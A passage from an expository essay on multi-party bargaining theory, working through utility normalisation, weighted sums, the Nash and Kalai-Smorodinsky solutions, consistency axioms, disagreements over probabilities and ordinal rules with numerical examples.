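Armstrong also noted that the scale counts a majority twice. Suppose nine parties share one goal and a tenth has the opposite goal. Each party gets 1 if its side wins and 0 otherwise. The random dictator belongs to the majority nine times out of ten, so each of the nine expects 0.9, which leaves a gap of 0.1 and gives a weight of 10. The tenth party expects 0.1 and has a gap of 0.9, so its weight is about 1.11. The nine have a combined weight of 90 and outweigh the tenth by 81 to 1, whereas equal weights would give 9 to 1.

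In general, suppose k of n parties are on one side. Each of them expects k/n from the lottery, so its gap is (n − k)/n and its weight is n/(n − k). The side's combined weight is kn/(n − k). By the same reasoning, the other side has a combined weight of (n − k)n/k. The ratio between them is

k² : (n − k)²

The square arises because each extra member adds its own weight to its side and also makes the lottery better for the members already on it. A majority of six to four therefore counts as 36 to 16, or 2.25 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1. If all the parties agree, the gap is zero and the weight is undefined.

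If the two goals are the only options, the majority wins on either scale. The choice of scale matters when a compromise is possible. Suppose another outcome would give the tenth party almost everything it wants, while each of the other nine loses a little. With equal weights, this outcome raises the sum if each of the nine loses less than about 1/9 of its range. On the random dictator scale, each must lose less than about 1/81.

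Armstrong's claim that the scale is "invariant under cloning" applies to duplicate options. Duplicate parties have a large effect, as a commenter pointed out. Minimum to maximum also ignores duplicate options, but under that scale nine identical parties count exactly nine times as much as one. The lottery leads to double counting because it uses the number of parties on each side to set the weights, and the sum then counts those parties again. Armstrong was not sure how serious this was, and he thought the obvious corrections would all cause problems with continuity.

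## Adding several utilities and maximising the total

For any number of parties, some outcome has the highest weighted total of utilities if the feasible set is closed and bounded and every weight is finite. But several outcomes may tie, and a tiny change in the weights can move the choice from one party's favourite to another's. The most that a party can lose also grows with the size of the group.

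### When a highest total exists

A set is closed if it contains every point that its members approach. Suppose three parties own a forest, and felling it in year t gives each of them a utility of 2 − 1/t, while never felling it gives them nothing. The total rises with each year they wait, approaching 6 but never reaching it. No best outcome exists, because the feasible set does not include (2, 2, 2) and so is not closed.

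A set is bounded if the utilities in it have upper and lower limits. Suppose A gains 3 units of utility for every unit B gives up, and B can give up units without limit. With equal weights, each unit B gives up adds 2 to the total, so the total has no maximum. A range normalisation would fail before the utilities are added, because A has no best outcome from which to measure its range.

The remaining condition fails when a party's range is zero. Suppose a hermit owns one unit of a resource and wants nothing that anyone else could provide. Controlling the others is worth nothing to the hermit, so the mutual worth solution divides the hermit's utility by zero.

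This is harmless if the parties consider only outcomes that leave nobody below the default. The hermit's utility is then the same in all of them, so leaving it out of the sum does not change which outcome has the highest total. But the mutual worth solution also allows outcomes that make a party worse off, and the two obvious fixes then give opposite results. If the sum leaves out the hermit, the others can take its unit. If the hermit's range is treated as a small positive number that shrinks towards zero, its weight grows without limit. With a range of 0.01 and two other parties, a loss of 0.02 to the hermit would cancel the largest total gain the others could make. In the limit, no agreement may leave the hermit worse off.

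Taking the limit seems the better fix, because it matches how the solution treats parties who want almost nothing. It also works for several hermits at once, since the default leaves them all where they are. But it gives a veto to anyone who is already content.

### Ties

If three parties with linear utilities and equal weights divide one unit of a resource, every division has the same total, so giving everything to A is as good as giving each party a third. In the dispute over the well, the two sites have utilities of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), so every lottery between them has a total of 2. Maximising the total therefore implies that the parties should dig, but it doesn't determine which site they should choose.

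Peitler treats all the tied outcomes together as the solution and leaves the choice among them to a further rule. The parties need such a rule if they act separately, as in Armstrong's proposal, where each party makes its own decisions to maximise the shared total. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road might get the same highest total by both keeping left or both keeping right, but they will crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

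The problem disappears when utilities are additively separable, because each party's contribution to the total then doesn't depend on what the others do. But the parties must still all use the same weights. Suppose A's decisions can still turn 1 unit of B's utility into 2 units of C's, while C's decisions can turn 1 unit of its own utility into 1 unit of B's. Making both changes leaves B where it was and gives C 1 more unit. Treutlein proved that parties who maximise differently weighted sums leave gains like this unused whenever the limits of what each can provide are smoothly curved.

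### When a small lead takes everything

If A's weight is even slightly higher than the others', any tie is broken and the party with linear utility takes the whole resource. Wei Dai raised this objection for two parties, and it applies to larger groups too.

Suppose A owns 34 units, B owns 33 and C owns 33. Acquiring all the others' units is worth 66 to A and 67 to B or C, so normalising gives A's utility about 1.5 per cent more weight. The sum is highest when A has all 100 units. A's normalised gain is then 1, while B and C each lose 33/67, or about 0.49. B and C therefore lose everything they own to raise the total from 0 to about 0.015.

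The jump can also make a party refuse an offer that would benefit everyone. A commenter under *Gains from trade* described a two-party case of this. In the present example, suppose an offer would give A 5 more units and B 7 more. B would then own 40 units to A's 39, and maximising the sum would give everything to B, so A is better off refusing.

Equal weights do not prevent jumps. In an example of Peitler's, an arbitrator can either divide a dollar between two agents or invest it in a risky technology that gives the second agent a dollar for certain and the first a dollar with probability λ. Without the technology, every division gives the same total, so an even split is one of many solutions. Investing gives a total of 1 + λ, so it is the only solution for any λ above zero. If λ is 0.01, a technology that adds 1 cent to the total can cut the first agent's expected share from 50 cents to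 1 cent.

Armstrong accepted that maximising a sum usually selects one end of a straight line, but replied that real preferences rarely produce long ones. To see how much curvature this defence needs, suppose three parties have weights of 1.01, 1 and 1, and a share x of the resource gives each a utility of x to the power a. At the maximum, a little more of the resource would add the same weighted utility whoever received it, so the shares are proportional to the weights raised to the power 1/(1 − a).

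| Utility of a share x | Share of the party with weight 1.01 | Share of each other party |
|---|---|---|
| x | 100% | 0% |
| x to the power 0.99 | 57% | 21% |
| x to the power 0.9 | 36% | 32% |
| Square root of x | 34% | 33% |

Moderate curvature removes the problem, but almost linear utilities remain very sensitive to the weights. Another commenter pointed out that preferences are roughly linear when little is at stake, as in many ordinary bargains. Armstrong replied that the weights are meant to cover all the parties' future dealings, whose combined stakes are much larger.

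He also denied that the richer party always wins. In his example, Alice has $1,000 and Bob has $1,100. Each would gain 1 normalised unit of utility from getting all the other's money. Losing everything would lower Alice's utility by 1 unit but Bob's by only 1/2. If utilities are linear between these points, the total is highest when Alice takes all the money. The poorer party wins in this case, but the other still loses everything.

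Bob also keeps his advantage when a third party joins Wei Dai's other example, where he wants only 0.9 more units and barely values them. Suppose Carol joins with one unit and, like Alice, values every unit equally. Full control is worth 2 to Alice, 2 to Carol and 0.1 to Bob. After normalisation, the extra units Bob wants count 1.11 each if they go to him, against 0.5 each if they go to Alice or Carol. Bob gets 1.9 units, as he did when he bargained with Alice alone, and the remaining 1.1 can go to Alice and Carol in any proportion.

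Bob barely values the extra units, but this doesn't affect the result. If a party values k more units equally and wants no more after that, its range is k times the value of one unit, so each unit counts 1/k after normalisation. Maximising the sum therefore gives extra units first to the party that wants the fewest.

### How far a party can fall below its default

Armstrong's argument that neither of two parties can lose more than 1 extends to n parties, with a higher limit. The chosen outcome must still have a total utility of at least zero, but the other n − 1 parties can contribute up to n − 1 between them, so one party's utility can fall as low as −(n − 1).

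With three parties, the outcome (−1.9, 1, 1) has a total of 0.1 and beats the default. Suppose two towns want a dam that would give each of them everything it could hope for, but would flood a third town's fields. The third town could gain at most 10 units of utility from controlling the others and would lose 19 from the flood, so its normalised utility would be −1.9, and maximising the sum would select the dam.

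Armstrong used the two-party bound to argue that a powerful party would not be reluctant to trade. His galactic republic could gain only one leaf from the slug, so it could lose no more than the equivalent of one leaf. If the republic bargained with a thousand slugs at once, and all their leaves together were still worth only one leaf to it, it could lose up to a thousand times as much.

Parties in a small minority can lose the most. If k of the n parties lose, the other n − k can gain at most n − k in total, and the losers' combined loss cannot exceed that amount. In a group of ten, a single loser could therefore lose up to 9, while nine equal losers could lose at most 1/9 each.

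Armstrong expected such losses to be rare. He imagined scattering a few random outcomes over the region where neither party gets more than 1 and the total is positive, and thought that the best of them would very likely benefit both parties. The same experiment gives less reassurance for larger groups:

| Parties | Largest possible loss | Chance that one random outcome harms nobody | Chance that the best of five harms nobody |
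|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | about 92% |
| 3 | 2 | 22% | about 62% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.04% | below 0.2% |

The chance in the third column is n!/nⁿ, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Real outcomes are not scattered evenly, so the table shows only a tendency. A commenter thought even the two-party figure was too optimistic, because outcomes with large gains for both sides are harder to find than the experiment assumes.

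### Not knowing which party one will be

Armstrong's argument for accepting this risk considers a party that does not know its position, and it extends directly to n parties. Let h be the normalised utility each party gets under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Since it is feasible for everyone to get h, the highest total is at least nh. A party equally likely to occupy each of the n positions therefore expects at least h from maximising the total.

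The objection that the sum of normalised utilities adds utilities in different units still applies. Suppose three parties with linear utilities own 98, 1 and 1 units of a resource. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution leaves everyone at the default, because nobody can gain without someone else losing. Under mutual worth, the richest party takes the other two units. Its normalised gain is 1, and each of the others loses 1/99. The average over the three positions is about 0.33, which looks like a substantial improvement. In units of the resource, however, the changes are +2, −1 and −1, which average zero.

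Pivato's assumption that the stakes are the same on average for every role fails here, because the richest party always has the smallest range.

Wei Dai also questioned whether parties know so little about their position. In his example, everyone has linear utility, and Alice is equally likely to meet Carol, who has slightly more than she does, or Dave, who has almost nothing. She is therefore equally likely to lose everything or gain very little. Armstrong agreed that she would do better under the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but replied that his argument was meant for a party with no idea whom it might meet, and that a party that knows more can look for a solution that suits it. This is a serious concession, since most parties have some idea of how they compare with the others.

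He also offered a variant that considers only outcomes that harm nobody. In the dispute over the dam, the variant would choose the default if the dam were the only alternative. With that choice, a party equally likely to be any of the three towns would give up an average gain of 0.033 to avoid a one-in-three chance of losing 1.9. By Armstrong's reasoning, it should take the chance, because its utilities already reflect its attitude to risk.

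The restriction excludes a larger share of outcomes in larger groups because it gives every party a veto. It would exclude half of the random outcomes with a positive total when there are two parties, and all but about one in 2,800 when there are ten.

The variant prevents takeovers, but a small lead can still have a large effect. If parties with 34, 33 and 33 units could produce 30 more by cooperating, they would all keep what they own, but A, the party with 34, would still get the whole surplus.

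### Choosing the compromise before the weights

Treutlein objects to choosing a compromise by normalising utilities because the result can leave a party worse off by its own estimate, and he argues that a rational party would refuse such a compromise. In his example, two parties have a default outcome of (0, 0), and the other possible outcomes are (−3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2). Each party's utilities have the same variance across the four outcomes, so normalising by variance gives the parties equal weights. The outcome with the highest total is then (−1, 3), which leaves the first party worse off than the default.

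The example is a slightly unfair test of the variance scale, because none of its outcomes would benefit the first party, so there is no reason to bargain. But the problem remains after adding an outcome of (0.5, 1), which benefits both parties. The weights become about 0.26 and 0.32, and the weighted total is still higher at (−1, 3) than at the new outcome (0.69 compared with 0.45).

Using mutual worth would avoid this mistake in the original example. The first party gains nothing from controlling the second, so its range is zero, and the limiting rule for the hermit would keep both parties at the default. Mutual worth can still fail the same test in other cases, as the dam example shows.

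Treutlein prefers to choose an outcome directly, for example with the Nash solution, and then work out the weights for which it has the highest total. Such weights exist for every Pareto optimal outcome of a closed convex feasible set. The combinations of utilities that would be better for every party than the chosen outcome, whether feasible or not, form a convex set. This set does not overlap with the feasible set, so a flat surface through the chosen outcome can separate the two. The surface determines weights for which all its points have the same total and no feasible outcome has a higher one. None of these weights can be negative, because the better combinations extend without limit in every party's favour and would otherwise cross the surface.

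Suppose three parties can reach any non-negative utilities whose squares add up to at most 1. The outcome (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) maximises the weighted total for the weights 2, 2 and 1, and (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) maximises it for the weights 1, 2 and 2. Every other outcome on the curved surface also maximises the total for its own weights. The theorem does not determine which weights the parties should use, because it justifies each outcome they might choose in the same way. For this reason, Treutlein sees no advantage in Armstrong's solution maximising a sum.

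*Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) explains that the converse of the theorem is only partly true. If every weight is positive, any outcome with the highest total is Pareto optimal, because an improvement for one party that harmed no one else would raise the total. But if a party has a weight of zero, its utility doesn't affect the total, so an outcome with the highest total may not be Pareto optimal. In the well problem with disposal of utility, for example, (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) is among the outcomes with the highest total under weights of 1, 1 and 0, although C could have 1 without the others losing anything. Requiring every weight to be positive would exclude some Pareto optimal outcomes. In the example with squares, (1, 0, 0) is Pareto optimal but has the highest total only if B and C have weights of zero.

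With two parties, this problem can be avoided by letting a weight approach zero, because the selected outcomes always approach a Pareto optimal one. Che and colleagues give an example in which this fails for three. In a slightly adapted version, the parties A, B and C can choose any outcome with utilities (a, b, 0), where a and b are non-negative and their squares add up to 1, or the separate outcome (0, 1, 1), or a lottery over these outcomes. With weights of 0.1, 0.995 and 0.001, the highest total is at about (0.1, 0.995, 0). If A's weight falls to zero and C's falls fast enough, the selected outcomes approach (0, 1, 0), which is not Pareto optimal because (0, 1, 1) is better for C and no worse for A or B.

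Che and colleagues show that an outcome is Pareto optimal exactly when it can be selected by maximising weighted sums of the parties' utilities in at most n rounds. Each round after the first maximises a new weighted sum among the outcomes that tied in the previous round, and the last round gives every party a positive weight. For lotteries over a finite list of options, a single round with positive weights is enough.

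Harsanyi's theorem also does not determine the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the addition with a pair of lotteries, and the same reasoning works for three people. In one lottery, all three get a prize with probability 1/3, and otherwise nobody does. In the other, exactly one of them gets a prize, and each is equally likely to get it. Each person has a one-in-three chance either way, so a group that respects its members' preferences must be indifferent between the lotteries. If the outcome with no prizes has a value of zero, the value of all three prizes together must equal the sum of the values of each prize alone. This shows that the values add up, but not how valuable one person's prize is compared with another's.

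### Whether a fair arbitrator may prefer a coin toss

Suppose an arbitrator must give an indivisible object to one of three equally deserving parties. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both require a lottery with equal odds. Peitler argues, from a two-party version of this case, that a rational arbitrator can't strictly prefer the lottery. Under the standard axioms for choices between lotteries, this lottery's value is the average of the values of its possible results, so it can't be better than all of them. The arbitrator may consider the lottery as good as giving the object directly to one of the parties, but must then accept either choice.

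Peitler turns this into two axioms. An outcome that is a solution without lotteries must remain one when lotteries are allowed, and a lottery between two solutions must itself be a solution. Only relative utilitarianism satisfies these axioms together with Pareto optimality, scale invariance, symmetry and a weak form of contraction independence, for any number of parties. The equal weights come from the symmetry axiom, not from the argument about lotteries. Peitler drops symmetry to represent differences in bargaining power, and the remaining axioms don't determine the weights.

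Most people would still toss the coin, and Peitler offers explanations consistent with the axioms. The parties may care about visibly equal treatment, which would make a public toss a different and better outcome than a secret one. A toss is also a natural way to break a tie, and it prevents a biased arbitrator from helping a friend. Peitler asks whether a secret toss by an unbiased arbitrator would still seem better than a direct decision.

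Some philosophers and economists answer that it would, because it gives everyone a chance. They reject the independence axiom, under which mixing each of two prospects with the same chance of a third cannot change which of the two is better. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list this among the standing objections to Harsanyi's theorem. Peitler mentions that the American Arbitration Association reports deciding clearly for one side in over 94.5 per cent of its cases. This is weak support, since many of those disputes are about who is legally in the right rather than how to share a gain.

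The argument also has less force without an arbitrator. Bargaining parties need not have a collective preference that satisfies the axioms. B and C each have a good reason to insist on the lottery, because they get nothing without it.

### When the parties disagree about probabilities

A further problem is that if the parties have different beliefs, fixed weights can make all of them worse off by their own estimates. Critch (2017) shows this in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* for players who jointly build a machine to act for them.

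In his example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, while Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. An even split would give each of them only 20.

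A robot with fixed weights cannot do this. If Alice's weight is below 1/3 of the total, the robot always gives the cake to Bob, and if her weight is above 2/3, the robot always gives it to Alice. Between these values, it always divides the cake evenly. Even if the robot uses the colour to break a tie at 1/3 or 2/3, one of them expects a utility of no more than 20.

The robot must instead multiply each player's weight by the probability that the player gave to what the robot observes. If the initial weights are equal and the cake looks red, the new weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1, and Alice gets the whole cake. Critch proved that every Pareto optimal policy works in this way, and the result extends to any number of players. Suppose three parties start with equal weights and give probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 to an event. If it occurs, their weights are then in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1.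 After a second event to which they gave the same probabilities, the ratio is 16 : 4 : 1. A normalisation can therefore supply only the starting weights, unless the parties share beliefs.

It is less clear that the parties should want the bet. Whatever colour the robot sees, the bet produces a total utility of 30, while an even split would produce 40. Both parties prefer the bet only because at least one of them is wrong. Brandl's rule, which averages the parties' beliefs, would give each colour a probability of one half. Each party's expected utility from the bet would then be 15, and the robot would choose the even split.

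Critch treats his result as only a partial solution. It does not ensure that each player gets at least what it could have without an agreement, and it does not choose between tied outcomes. He suggests that slightly adjusting the utility functions could prevent ties by making the frontier curved.

### False reports

Joint maximisation also requires the parties to reveal their utilities, and they may have reasons to lie. Suppose three parties must choose between X, which gives them utilities of (0.2, 0.9, 0.9), and Y, which gives them (0.9, 0.3, 0.2). X has the higher total, 2.0 against 1.4. If the first party claims that its utility for X is −0.5, the declared total for X falls to 1.3 and the group chooses Y.

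In Armstrong's two-party version of this lie, the liar must keep its declared range unchanged, which it can do by claiming that some option the other party hates is the liar's utopia. The method also works in larger groups, although the lies may have to be bigger. Since the others contribute at most n − 1 to the total, a party can block any outcome by claiming it would lose more than n − 1. The mutual worth scale allows this because it fixes how much a party can claim to gain but doesn't limit how much it can claim to lose.

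Armstrong expected that if everyone lies in this way, the outcome would usually be the default. The minimum-to-maximum scale keeps every declared utility between 0 and 1, so a false report can change an outcome's total by at most 1, however many parties there are.

Peitler designed a game that prevents inflated claims when the parties know one another's utilities but the arbitrator does not. Each party proposes an outcome and states how much it is worth to each party, on a scale from 0 at the default to 1 at that party's best outcome. If all the proposals agree, the arbitrator carries them out. If there are two different proposals, each party in turn may accept the one with the higher claimed total or choose a lottery instead. The lottery gives that party its favourite outcome with a probability equal to the utility claimed for it, and otherwise leads to the default. If the claim is too high,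 the party does better by choosing the lottery. If there are three or more different proposals, the one with the highest claimed total below n wins. This prevents a stable disagreement because parties have a reason to keep outbidding one another.

In equilibrium, everyone proposes the same outcome, which has the highest normalised total. The proof assumes that each party's favourite outcome leaves the others at the default, and that at least one outcome with the highest total makes everybody better off. If several outcomes tie for the highest total, the parties never agree on one that leaves some party with no gain.

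For two parties, Peitler showed that no game can produce all the tied outcomes and nothing else. Suppose two parties are dividing a dollar, and either could get all of it in equilibrium. Each could then use its strategy from the equilibrium that gives it the dollar. Neither could gain by changing its strategy alone, because the other's strategy keeps its payoff at zero. Both getting nothing would therefore also be an equilibrium outcome, although every division of the dollar has a higher total.

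## Solutions that need no common scale fixed in advance

The Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over the default, so nobody has to choose a scale first. Its definition is the same for any number of parties, although Nash proved his theorem only for two. Lensberg (1985), in *Stability, Collective Choice and Separable Welfare*, suggests that Nash stopped at two because larger groups might form coalitions, which the model leaves out. Ray and Vohra (2025) note that the extension to more parties is easy if one ignores coalitions.

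### The highest product and its weights

If some outcome makes every party better off than the default, exactly one outcome has the highest product, whereas several can tie for the highest sum. If two different outcomes tied for the highest product, a coin toss between them would give each party the average of its two gains. The average of two unequal positive numbers is greater than the square root of their product, so the coin toss would have a higher product than either outcome. As with two parties, rescaling a party's utility doesn't change which outcome is chosen.

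In the dispute over the well, the parties' utilities are (p, q, p + q), and their product is pq(p + q). The product is highest when the parties dig for certain and choose the site by a fair coin toss, which gives (1/2, 1/2, 1). The lexicographic solution selects the same outcome.

With two parties, the Nash outcome also maximises a weighted sum, and the same is true in larger groups. Let g₁, g₂ and g₃ be the three parties' gains at the Nash outcome and x₁, x₂ and x₃ their gains at any other feasible outcome. The parties could agree to a lottery that gives the other outcome a tiny probability ε. Party 1's gain would then change by the fraction ε(x₁ − g₁)/g₁, and the same formula applies to the others. For tiny changes, the fractional change in a product is the sum of the fractional changes in its factors. The product is already as high as possible, so this sum cannot be positive. It follows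 that

x₁/g₁ + x₂/g₂ + x₃/g₃ ≤ 3

When each party's weight is one divided by its gain at the Nash outcome, the weighted total of the gains is at most 3 for three parties, or n for n parties. The Nash outcome reaches this limit, so it has the highest weighted total.

In the well problem the weights are 2, 2 and 1. These weights alone do not identify the outcome, because every lottery between the two sites has the same weighted total, 3.

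The weights show how stable the outcome is. Suppose the parties discover a new outcome worth k to each. Its weighted total is 5k, so the Nash solution stays at (1/2, 1/2, 1) until k exceeds 0.6. The lexicographic solution switches as soon as k exceeds 0.5.

The inequality also guarantees each party a minimum gain. If an outcome leaves nobody below the default, none of the three terms can be negative, so no such outcome gives a party more than three times the gain it gets from the solution. Each party therefore receives at least a third of its ideal gain, or 1/n of it in a group of n.

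Small differences between the parties have only small effects on the Nash solution. When parties with 34, 33 and 33 units can produce 30 more by cooperating, it gives each of them 10, whereas the cautious variant of mutual worth gives all 30 to the party with 34.

### When some parties take their shares and leave

Lensberg describes a bricklayer, a carpenter and a painter who can build a house for a fixed sum and let an arbiter divide the money. The bricklayer does his part, collects his share and leaves. The carpenter then refuses to start unless he gets more of what remains. If the arbiter's rule would now give the carpenter more, the original division was not a stable agreement.

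Lensberg's consistency axiom excludes such rules. The bilateral version discussed earlier applies only when two parties remain, while the multilateral version requires any remaining group to keep the agreed division. John Harsanyi proposed the bilateral version in 1959 and showed that if a continuous solution satisfies it and agrees with the Nash solution for two parties, it does so for any number of parties.

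The Nash solution passes the test because, once C's gain is fixed, maximising the product of all three gains is the same as maximising the product of the other two.

Lensberg proved that the Nash solution is the only one that satisfies consistency, Pareto optimality, scale invariance and anonymity (swapping the parties' names only swaps their utilities). His theorem doesn't use contraction independence, the most disputed of Nash's axioms. It also holds if we require Pareto optimality only in problems with one party, where it means that the party gets its best outcome.

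Like Nash's own proof, Lensberg's starts from a two-party problem in units that make the Nash outcome (1, 1), so no feasible outcome has a total above 2. The problem may be asymmetric, in which case symmetry alone doesn't determine the solution. So Lensberg adds more parties, arranges them all in a circle, and gives every neighbouring pair a copy of the problem while everyone else gets 1. The larger problem consists of all lotteries over these copies.

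Every party has the same role in the circle, and their utilities never sum to more than the number of parties. Anonymity and Pareto optimality therefore give everyone 1. Suppose everyone except one neighbouring pair then leaves with 1. If the circle is large enough, that pair faces the original problem, so consistency requires its solution to be (1, 1).

If the circle is too small, lotteries over the other copies could add new outcomes for the pair. The size needed depends on the length of the straight part of the feasible set's edge through (1, 1). If that part runs only from (0.9, 1.1) to (1.1, 0.9), the construction uses 11 parties. Further steps cover the remaining two-party problems and larger groups.

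The argument assumes an unlimited supply of potential parties. An example from Thomson (2020), in *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity*, helps to explain why. One outcome gives B a utility of 1 and the others nothing, while another gives A and C 1 each and B nothing. If the second outcome has probability t, the product of the three utilities is t²(1 − t), so the Nash solution sets t at 2/3. But every t from 1/2 to 1 passes the test for each pair. For example, if C leaves with 0.9, A and B can no longer lower t below 0.9, and keeping t at 0.9 gives them the largest product still available.

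For the case where only three parties could ever exist, Lensberg constructed a solution that satisfies all four axioms but differs from the Nash outcome in a problem of this kind. Its outcome changes abruptly when the problem changes slightly, so adding continuity as an axiom makes the Nash solution the only one that satisfies them all again. Thomson obtained the same result with a weaker form of continuity.

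Lensberg proved more generally that any solution satisfying Pareto optimality, continuity and pairwise consistency maximises a sum of increasing functions of the parties' utilities. If the solution must also be scale invariant, each function has to be a logarithm multiplied by a positive constant, which may differ between parties. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the result is a weighted Nash solution.

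Kıbrıs interprets these constants, the exponents in the product, as bargaining power. In the well problem, doubling A's exponent makes A's site twice as likely as B's. Changing C's exponent has no effect, because C gets 1 from either site. As with a weighted sum, the theory doesn't determine how much power each party should have.

### Two objections to the product

The Nash solution needs a default, meaning what each party gets if they don't agree, and its result can depend heavily on which default the parties use. Suppose three parties with linear utilities divide 12 units. If each would get nothing without an agreement, they receive 4 each. If A could get 3 units on its own and the others still nothing, A receives those 3 plus a third of the remaining 9, for a total of 6, and the others receive 3 each.

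In this example, each unit added to A's fallback raises A's share by 2/3 of a unit. With two parties the gain would be 1/2, and with n parties it is 1 − 1/n, so improving one's own fallback brings a larger gain in larger groups. A gains less by harming someone else's fallback. If A lowers B's by one unit, B loses 2/3 but A gains only 1/3, because C gains the other 1/3.

Critics also object that the Nash solution ignores how good the parties' best outcomes are. Suppose three parties with linear utilities share one unit and get a third each. If C then becomes unable to use more than a third, the Nash solution doesn't change, and C gets the most it can use. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would lower C's share to 1/7 and give the others 3/7 each. A defender of the Nash solution can reply that C was never going to get more than a third, so it is no worse off when larger shares become useless to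 it. A critic can answer that C's claim to a third depended partly on being able to use more.

It is harder to defend a solution that makes a party worse off when its own opportunities improve. Suppose the options for A, B and C are (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75), together with lotteries over them. The Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75, 0.75), which has the highest product of utilities. If the option (1, 1, 0.7) is added, C can have more than before at almost every level of utility for A and B, while the combinations available to A and B stay the same. Yet the Nash solution moves to (1, 1, 0.7), which lowers C's utility from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and lexicographic solutions both raise everyone to about 0.77.

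The product allows this because a large enough percentage gain for A and B can outweigh a loss for C. Lensberg traced the conflict to scale invariance. Replacing that axiom with individual monotonicity, while keeping his other three, leaves only the lexicographic solution applied to the original utilities. Doubling one party's utility function could then change the outcome, so the parties would need a common scale.

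### Using only the order of preferences

Scale invariance means that multiplying a utility function by a constant doesn't change the solution, but changing its curvature can. In the tariff example, replacing the candidate country's utility of √t with t would leave its ranking of the tariffs unchanged but raise the Nash tariff from 1/3 to 1/2. A country can exploit this by misreporting its utility function. In a small game that Kıbrıs analyses, each side chooses which utility function to declare and does best by claiming to be indifferent to risk.

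An ordinal solution depends only on how each party ranks the outcomes, so it stays the same under any increasing transformation of any party's utility. With two parties, the only ordinal solutions are trivial, but non-trivial ones exist with three.

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proved in 1969 that the only ordinal solutions for two parties are the two dictatorships and the rule that always selects the default. Kıbrıs demonstrates the argument with two parties whose utilities are t and 1 − t. Replacing the candidate's utility u = t with √u and the Union's utility v = 1 − t with 1 − √(1 − v) gives √t and 1 − √t. These still add up to 1, so the transformed problem has exactly the same feasible combinations as the original.

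A solution must therefore select the same pair of utilities in both problems, and an ordinal solution must also select the same tariff. An even split fails because the tariff that gives (0.5, 0.5) in the first problem gives (0.71, 0.29) in the second. Only a tariff of 0, a tariff of 1 and no agreement meet both requirements.

When three parties share one unit, the only transformations of their utilities that keep the total fixed are those that change nothing. Suppose A gives a little to B while C's share stays fixed. The transformed utilities must still have the same total, so A's loss in transformed utility must equal B's gain. Since C's share could have been anything, this must hold for every combination of starting shares for A and B. The transformations must therefore be straight lines, and because they must also run from 0 to 1, they leave every utility as it was.

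The Shapley-Shubik rule uses this. *A non-cooperative approach to the ordinal Shapley-Shubik rule* (Vidal-Puga, 2015) traces the rule's first documented appearance to a 1982 book by Martin Shubik. The rule starts at the default and repeatedly calculates a claim for each party. The first claims are set so that any two parties could receive theirs, with nothing left over, if the third stayed at the default. When three parties share one unit, each therefore first claims 1/2.

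The three claims add up to 1.5, so the parties cannot all have them. In the next step, any two parties must be able to receive their new claims if the third receives its previous one. If one party has 1/2, the other two can have 1/4 each. These claims are too low, and the following step raises them to 3/8. Each new claim is half of what the previous claim leaves, and the claims approach 1/3.

In general, a step replaces the claims (a, b, c) with new claims (a′, b′, c′) for which (a, b′, c′), (a′, b, c′) and (a′, b′, c) are all Pareto optimal. Vidal-Puga explains why exactly one set of first claims exists. Choosing a′ determines b′ and c′, because (a′, b′, c) and (a′, b, c′) must be Pareto optimal. If a′ is very low, B's and C's claims are too high to meet together. As a′ rises, both claims fall, and at exactly one value of a′ they just become feasible together.

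The following table repeats the calculation with a utility for A equal to the square root of its share.

| Step | Claims when utility equals share | Claims when A's utility is the square root of its share |
|---|---|---|
| Default | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | (0.71, 0.50, 0.50) |
| 2 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) |
| 3 | (0.38, 0.38, 0.38) | (0.61, 0.38, 0.38) |
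| Limit | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.58, 0.33, 0.33) |

A's utilities differ between the columns, but they represent the same share at every step. In the right-hand column, the Nash solution would give A only a fifth of the resource and each of the others two fifths.

The same procedure fails for two parties. Each would first claim everything, since the other stays at the default. If the other then received everything, each could claim nothing, so the claims would alternate forever between the ideal point and the default.

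For three parties the rule is Pareto optimal and symmetric as well as ordinal, but it needs a feasible set in which a party can always give up some utility to help another. The well problem doesn't meet this condition. The first step would require a Pareto optimal outcome that leaves C at 0, but none exists because C can always gain from a well without making A or B worse off.

Vidal-Puga also designed a negotiation that leads to the rule. Two parties reach a provisional agreement, the third makes one of them a counter-offer, and a party left out of a deal can usually send the talks to another round. As the permitted number of rounds grows, the equilibrium approaches the Shapley-Shubik outcome. This equilibrium is unique under additional assumptions about what indifferent parties do.

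Dov Samet and Zvi Safra have found families of ordinal solutions for more than three parties. When four parties divide one unit in a single round, Vidal-Puga's extension of his negotiation gives (1/3, 0, 0, 2/3), which matches none of the solutions he compares it with. So ordinal invariance is possible in larger groups, but it doesn't lead to one obvious rule.

A solution that uses only preference order ignores how strongly each party prefers one outcome to another. For example, the Shapley-Shubik rule treats a party that desperately needs a third of the resource and barely values the rest the same as one that values every unit equally, because both rank the outcomes in the same order. Parties who can agree to lotteries reveal more than a ranking, and they may see no reason to ignore the extra information.

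### Settling two matters together

Parties often bargain over several matters, and the Nash solution can make some of them regret combining the talks. Suppose A and B divide 2 units, which both value equally, and get 1 each. In a second matter, they have no conflict, and A can get 2 while B gets 0.1. Separate talks give A a total of 3 and B 1.1. In combined talks, the Nash solution gives each of them 2.05, so A would insist on keeping the matters separate.

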